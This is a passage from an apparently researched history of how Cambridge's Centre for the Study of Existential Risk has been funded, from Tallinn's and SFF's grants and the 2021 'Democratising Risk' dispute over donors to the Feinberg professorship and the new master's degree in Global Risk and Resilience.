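Tallinn also kept giving, mostly through intermediaries. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) takes applications, has them evaluated and recommends grants to donors, of whom Tallinn is by far the largest. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US charity that gives university research groups money and services. Published totals for CSER's funding by these routes differ. Some listings show only $20,000 for a collaboration with BERI in 2020 and $145,000 for CSER in 2021, while the figure for SFF's support on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, is over $200,000 by June 2022.

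The forum's figure is correct. The full list of recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund has two grants from 2019 that the shorter listings leave out:

| Round | Source | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2019 | SFF's own fund | CSER | $40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | SFF's own fund | CSER | $50,000 |
| First half of 2020 | Tallinn | BERI, for its collaboration with CSER | $20,000 |
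| First half of 2021 | Tallinn | CSER | $145,000 |
| First half of 2021 | Tallinn | BERI, for its collaboration with CSER | $37,000 |
| 2024 | Tallinn | AI: Futures and Responsibility, Cambridge | $280,000 |

CSER itself therefore received $235,000, and the collaboration with BERI another $57,000. The $90,000 from 2019 was almost certainly Tallinn's money too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund started that year with about $2 million that BERI had received from Tallinn, and its two 2019 rounds totalled $1.8 million.

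All of these grants were for general support, which Ó hÉigeartaigh had been short of since 2014, and they gave Tallinn no say over any particular research project. But the sums were modest. The $292,000 for CSER and the BERI collaboration was little more than half of what TWCF was paying each year.

Most of Tallinn's later money for Cambridge went to researchers who worked on AI, his main concern from the start. In the round that brought CSER $145,000, SFF recommended that he give $1,000,000 to David Krueger's new AI safety group elsewhere in Cambridge. It also recommended $171,000 for the parliamentary group on future generations. CSER is not listed as a recipient in any later round up to 2026, and the 2024 grant went to the AI programme it shares with CFI. SFF's evaluators also influenced these decisions, and they may simply have rated the AI groups' applications more highly.

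### The dispute over donors and research

In December 2021 Luke Kemp and Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at FHI in Oxford, published *Democratising Risk*, which criticised how their field studies existential risk. They had earlier advised a United Nations panel on AI with two of Kemp's colleagues at CSER, including Ó hÉigeartaigh.

Most of the paper is about ethics and method. Cremer and Kemp argued that the field was dominated by a "techno-utopian approach", which combined the beliefs that humanity should use technology to transcend its present limits, that a future with more happy lives is better, and that effects on the very distant future matter most. Few people hold all three beliefs, yet researchers had built them into the definition of existential risk, so failing to reach an advanced technological future could count as a catastrophe, as extinction does. Cremer and Kemp feared that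 governments might use such reasoning to justify dangerous measures. They wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which future is best, and to give a much wider range of people a say in how to respond to the risk of extinction.

Cremer made the charge about money most sharply in a post on the EA Forum, published alongside the paper. She wrote that senior scholars had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders who shared the views it criticised. Some had told her and Kemp privately that they could lose grants from bodies such as Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field, if they criticised leading effective altruists. Cremer said that she and Kemp did not know whether these fears were justified, but that a field in which people had them was not free. She called for less dependence on a few very rich donors, open funding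 decisions and protection for whistleblowers.

Cremer's account is good evidence that some researchers were afraid, but much weaker evidence that any donor had punished a critic. The conversations were private and she did not name the scholars. She also reported that some of them had told her the field already welcomed criticism and that the "techno-utopian approach" was not a real school of thought. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, replied on the forum that he was sorry the two had been made to worry about funding, and offered to help find money for critical work. Critics who accepted would have depended on the same circle of donors.

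CSER depended less on that circle than many groups in the field. Open Philanthropy was not among the ten donors it thanked in 2019, and its largest known grants in these years came from TWCF and a charity funded by Trinity College. A postdoc at CSER could still have felt the pressure Cremer described, because contracts were short and the next job might well be at an institute that effective altruists funded.

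CSER's researchers had criticised their own field before. A paper listed in the centre's early 2020 report found that people in the existential risk community often relied on poorly made estimates of the chance of catastrophe when better methods existed. Another publication on the same list attributed the field's slow progress partly to the "political, philosophical, and economic context" in which it had developed. It proposed a committed funder free of that context and recommended the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, for the role. Avin had reviewed a different remedy, in which funders award some research grants by lottery.

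Kemp was also the lead author of the centre's best-known paper of the period, *Climate Endgame*, published with ten co-authors in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in August 2022. It argued that scientists had neglected the worst outcomes of climate change, including the collapse of societies and human extinction, and proposed a research programme on how famine, extreme weather, war and disease might combine. Many effective altruists ranked climate change well below AI and engineered pandemics as a threat to human survival. The publication of this paper and of *Democratising Risk* is some evidence that donors were not vetting CSER's subjects. But Cremer and Kemp worried more about work that researchers quietly drop for fear of losing money, which would not appear in a list of publications.

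## Paying for lasting posts, 2023 to 2026

CSER's second Templeton grant ended in November 2022, and the Isaac Newton Trust's money for postdocs was due to run out in August 2024. The two largest gifts on record since then have each paid for one senior post instead of a research programme. The first paid for a director for five years, and the second for a professor indefinitely.

### The Future of Life Institute's grant

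The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists the first gift as $1,000,000 in its public record, *University of Cambridge* (2023). According to the record, FLI's support over the previous year allowed CSER to fund "a full five-year position for its next Director", and CSER could not otherwise have recruited a director "of this caliber". That is plausible, because Price had led the centre on the salary of his Cambridge chair, and a professor from outside would need a new salary. If the whole grant went to the directorship, it would come to $200,000 a year.

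Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University in New York, became CSER's director in July 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been interim director, stayed at the centre to concentrate on AI governance and safety, according to its announcement, *New CSER Director Prof Matthew Connelly*.

FLI does not seem to have been funding AI research with this grant, although it is best known for its work on AI. The grant record lists CSER's work in 2022 as an example of what a director would support: 24 publications, including *Climate Endgame* and a paper on preparing for huge volcanic eruptions, and a conference on catastrophic risk with a fortnight of events and a dozen academic visitors. It mentions AI only as one of several subjects on which CSER had advised governments.

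FLI's earlier grant was much narrower. In 2015 it awarded £1 million jointly to CSER and FHI in Oxford for a centre that would "focus explicitly on the long-term impacts of AI", according to CSER's *1 million grant for research into long term impact*. Neither group has published how they divided the money. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) names the original donors as Musk and Open Philanthropy. Musk was paying for a $10 million programme at FLI, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* (2015). CSER therefore received some of Open Philanthropy's money indirectly, though it did not name Open Philanthropy among its donors in 2019.

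The Future of Life Institute's later money came from cryptocurrency. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, and holders of the Shiba Inu cryptocurrency funded a $25 million grants programme on existential risk, which the institute announced during the COVID-19 pandemic. This programme may well have paid for the directorship.

Tallinn was one of FLI's founders, along with the physicist Max Tegmark and Viktoriya Krakovna, according to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*. He had helped to start both the organisation that made the grant and the one that received it, which may have made FLI more willing to consider CSER. But judging by its known donors, FLI was spending other people's money, so its grants do not belong in a total of Tallinn's own gifts.

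### A change of director after eighteen months

Connelly left in January 2025, with three and a half of the five years left. He returned to Columbia as vice dean for AI initiatives and kept a seat on CSER's advisory board. CSER's advert for his successor, *Director (Fixed term)*, closed in November 2024 and offered only one year at first, full-time or part-time. During that year the centre would make the case for a permanent directorship, "conditional on the success" of a new master's degree.

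The one-year offer is strange because CSER had recently secured five years of funding for the same job. CSER did not mention FLI in the advert, and neither organisation has published what happened to the rest of the grant. FLI may have restricted the grant to Connelly, or the post may have cost more than $200,000 a year. CSER may also have still had the money and offered one year as a precaution while it worked out a longer plan. The short offer makes it less likely, but does not rule out, that the centre had three and a half years' salary available for any director it chose.

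S.M. Amadae, a political scientist at the University of Helsinki, became director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. She still held the post well after her first year ended, when Feder (2026) interviewed her for *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* in Physics Today. CSER has not announced whether the directorship is now permanent.

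### The Feinberg professorship

Carl Feinberg made his fortune in business software. He had previously endowed a chair in theoretical physics at the Institute for Advanced Study, which went to Juan Maldacena, according to the Institute's *Carl P. Feinberg Professorship Established in the School of Natural Sciences*.

Feinberg came to CSER through his friend Martin Rees. According to the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, he first discussed with Rees and Connelly how best to support the centre. They then brought in Cambridge in America, which raises money for the university in the United States. The result was the Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk, with a "multi-million-dollar endowment". The university has not published the exact sum. Feinberg asked for the professorship to include Rees's name, according to the university's *Spotlight on cultivation*, which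 presents the gift as a model of cooperation between fundraisers and two successive directors.

FLI's grant paid for a director who stayed only eighteen months, but in that time Connelly helped start the talks that led to a permanent chair.

Feinberg hoped the gift would let CSER continue its work "and maybe even expand its scope somewhat". He listed a broad range of dangers: a flood or solar flare that cuts off a region's electricity, pandemics, "AI run amok", nuclear confrontation and climate change. He wanted more people to recognise such threats and society to become more resilient to them. Neither he nor the university described any narrower condition on the professor's research.

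Rees called the donation "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University". The reason lies in how an endowment works. As an illustration, suppose a donor gives £4 million, a round figure that has nothing to do with Feinberg's actual gift:

1. The university invests the £4 million and earns 6.5% in the first year, or £260,000. Prices rise by 2.5%.
2. It spends £160,000, or 4% of the original sum, on the professor's salary, pension and other costs.
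3. The other £100,000 stays in the fund, which grows to £4.1 million.
4. The next year, 4% of the fund is £164,000, so the money for the post has kept up with prices.

The university can repeat this for as long as its investments do well enough. In bad years it has to spend less or use some of the capital. If the £4 million were not invested, it would run out after about 20 years as the cost of the post rose with prices.

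The figure in the example is realistic for Cambridge. In 2024 the university proposed a permanent Hong Kong Jockey Club Professorship of Global Health, supported by a gift of about £4.2 million, according to the Cambridge University Reporter's *Notices by the General Board* (2024).

The chair pays for one permanent professorship, but CSER still has to find money for postdocs, events and support staff. Amadae called the gift "a springboard" and hoped it would help attract other gifts on the same scale.

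The chair may still be vacant. The university did not name a holder in either of its accounts of the gift, and the Institute for Technology and Humanity lists Amadae as CSER's director but not as holder of the chair.

### What the university provides

Since 2023 the Institute for Technology and Humanity has housed CSER alongside CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. It is the administrative department for all three centres within the School of Arts and Humanities, according to CSER's advertisement for an administrative assistant. This should make it easier for CSER to get support staff, which most of its grants in 2016 did not allow it to hire. But the assistant's post initially had funding for only two years.

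The university's larger contribution has been to make CSER a teaching department as well as a research centre. It advertised two posts, which closed to applicants in September 2024, for people to design and lead an MPhil (a one-year master's degree) in Global Risk and Resilience and do most of the teaching (University of Cambridge, *Assistant Professor*). The salary was £45,585 to £57,696. Cambridge advertised a third post in early 2026 and called the degree "popular" (University of Cambridge, *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*). CSER also recruited a co-ordinator for the students (CSER, 2024).

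Most of these jobs have an end date:

| Post | Advert or gift | Length of funding |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative assistant | Early 2024 | Two years at first |
| Postgraduate co-ordinator | August 2024 | Three years at first |
| Third assistant professor | Early 2026 | Three years at first |
| First two assistant professors | September 2024 | Four years |
| Director, under FLI's grant | 2023 | Five years |
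| Director, after Connelly | November 2024 | One year at first |
| Rees Feinberg Professor | About 2025 | Indefinite |

The assistant professors have somewhat longer contracts than CSER's first postdocs, who came for two or three years, but the university has not promised to keep them on. It did not name the source of their salaries in either advert, and it expected the first two to apply for outside grants, mainly as lead researchers.

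### The master's degree

The first students, about 30 people from 14 countries, started in October 2025. Their backgrounds included mathematics, philosophy, medicine and politics. Feder reported that they graduated in July 2026 and were moving into finance, the civil service, think tanks and other work.

Unlike CSER's foundation grants, a degree brings in fees every year without a new grant application, as long as enough students apply. Cambridge generally charges overseas students more than British ones. This income is probably why CSER linked a permanent directorship to the degree's success. However, a poor year for recruitment would now be a financial problem as well as an academic one. CSER has not published its share of the fees or what the course costs to run.

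Applicants can compete for Gates Cambridge Scholarships, which support students from outside the UK across the university. For the course starting in October 2027, the main deadline for both places and funding is 8 December 2026, according to the University of Cambridge. The deadline for Gates applicants in the United States was 14 October.

A doctorate in Global Risk and Resilience will take its first students in October 2027. The University of Cambridge plans for them to work with supervisors from many disciplines. CSER has wanted money for doctoral students since at least 2016. The new degree will give these students a formal place at the centre, but they will still need funding.

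The MPhil's content partly addresses the criticisms Cremer and Kemp made of the field in 2021. Students learn about the range of views on existential risk and the "pitfalls of irresponsible practices" in research, and practise judging work from different ethical standpoints. However, no published source connects the syllabus to that dispute, and a good course on a contested subject would probably cover these things anyway.

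### The directors' interests and the centre's subjects

Connelly studied official secrecy. His History Lab project used data science to analyse how states hide information on intelligence, surveillance and weapons of mass destruction. He had also run a research programme on the history and future of planetary threats and was writing a book on "the history of the end of the world", according to CSER's *Matthew Connelly*.

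There is little sign that Connelly turned the centre towards history. While he was director, the university wrote the job descriptions for the first two assistant professors. The skills and subjects it wanted included systems modelling, horizon-scanning, biosecurity, volcanoes and AI, but not historical research. CSER had been working on most of those listed for years. Connelly seems to have had more influence on how CSER paid for its posts than on what it studied.

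Amadae's influence is easier to see. She studies nuclear war, collective action on climate change, and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. In 2025 CSER advertised for a part-time research assistant to work with her on AI and governance and on nuclear war. In 2026 it launched an open textbook and online course on nuclear weapons she had developed with colleagues in Cambridge and Helsinki. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, she argued that a new arms race was beginning and that citizens needed to understand it. CSER has also taken part in role-playing exercises with military leaders. Amadae told Feder it was "eye-opening how easy it was" to persuade them to buy more types of weapons.

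Other current work has little to do with Amadae's specialism. One researcher developed a bond index to help large investors see where their money goes and avoid fossil fuels or AI if they choose. This is close to what Quigley joined CSER to study in 2019. Others have worked inside government agencies on subjects including online regulation. Nuclear weapons were also not a new subject for the centre, since Amadae had written about AI and nuclear weapons with Avin before she became director.

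The new chair is in "Global Risk", and both new degrees are in "Global Risk and Resilience". The term "global risk" had already appeared in the second Templeton grant in 2019. The university described the MPhil as the first full-time postgraduate course in "Existential Risk Studies" but did not use that phrase in its title. A broader name may appeal more to students who want jobs in government or finance, but CSER has not explained the choice.

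### CSER's finances in 2026

CSER has not published overall accounts for 2025 or 2026, so its total income for those years is unknown. Its job adverts show that it was still hiring on short-term money. In April 2026 it advertised for a fixed-term researcher on Evidence Exchange, a programme to help civil servants and the public use academic research. The programme is funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026). UKRI now includes the Arts and Humanities Research Council, which had turned CSER down in its early years. CSER had first asked public funders to support a programme on existential risk, but the new money is for connecting research with policy.

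In an undated advert from 2023 or later, CSER offered another fixed-term post, on environmental risks, for someone with a technical doctorate who was still developing a research agenda. The university still asks for donations to the centre, including small regular ones by direct debit, on its fundraising page, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*.
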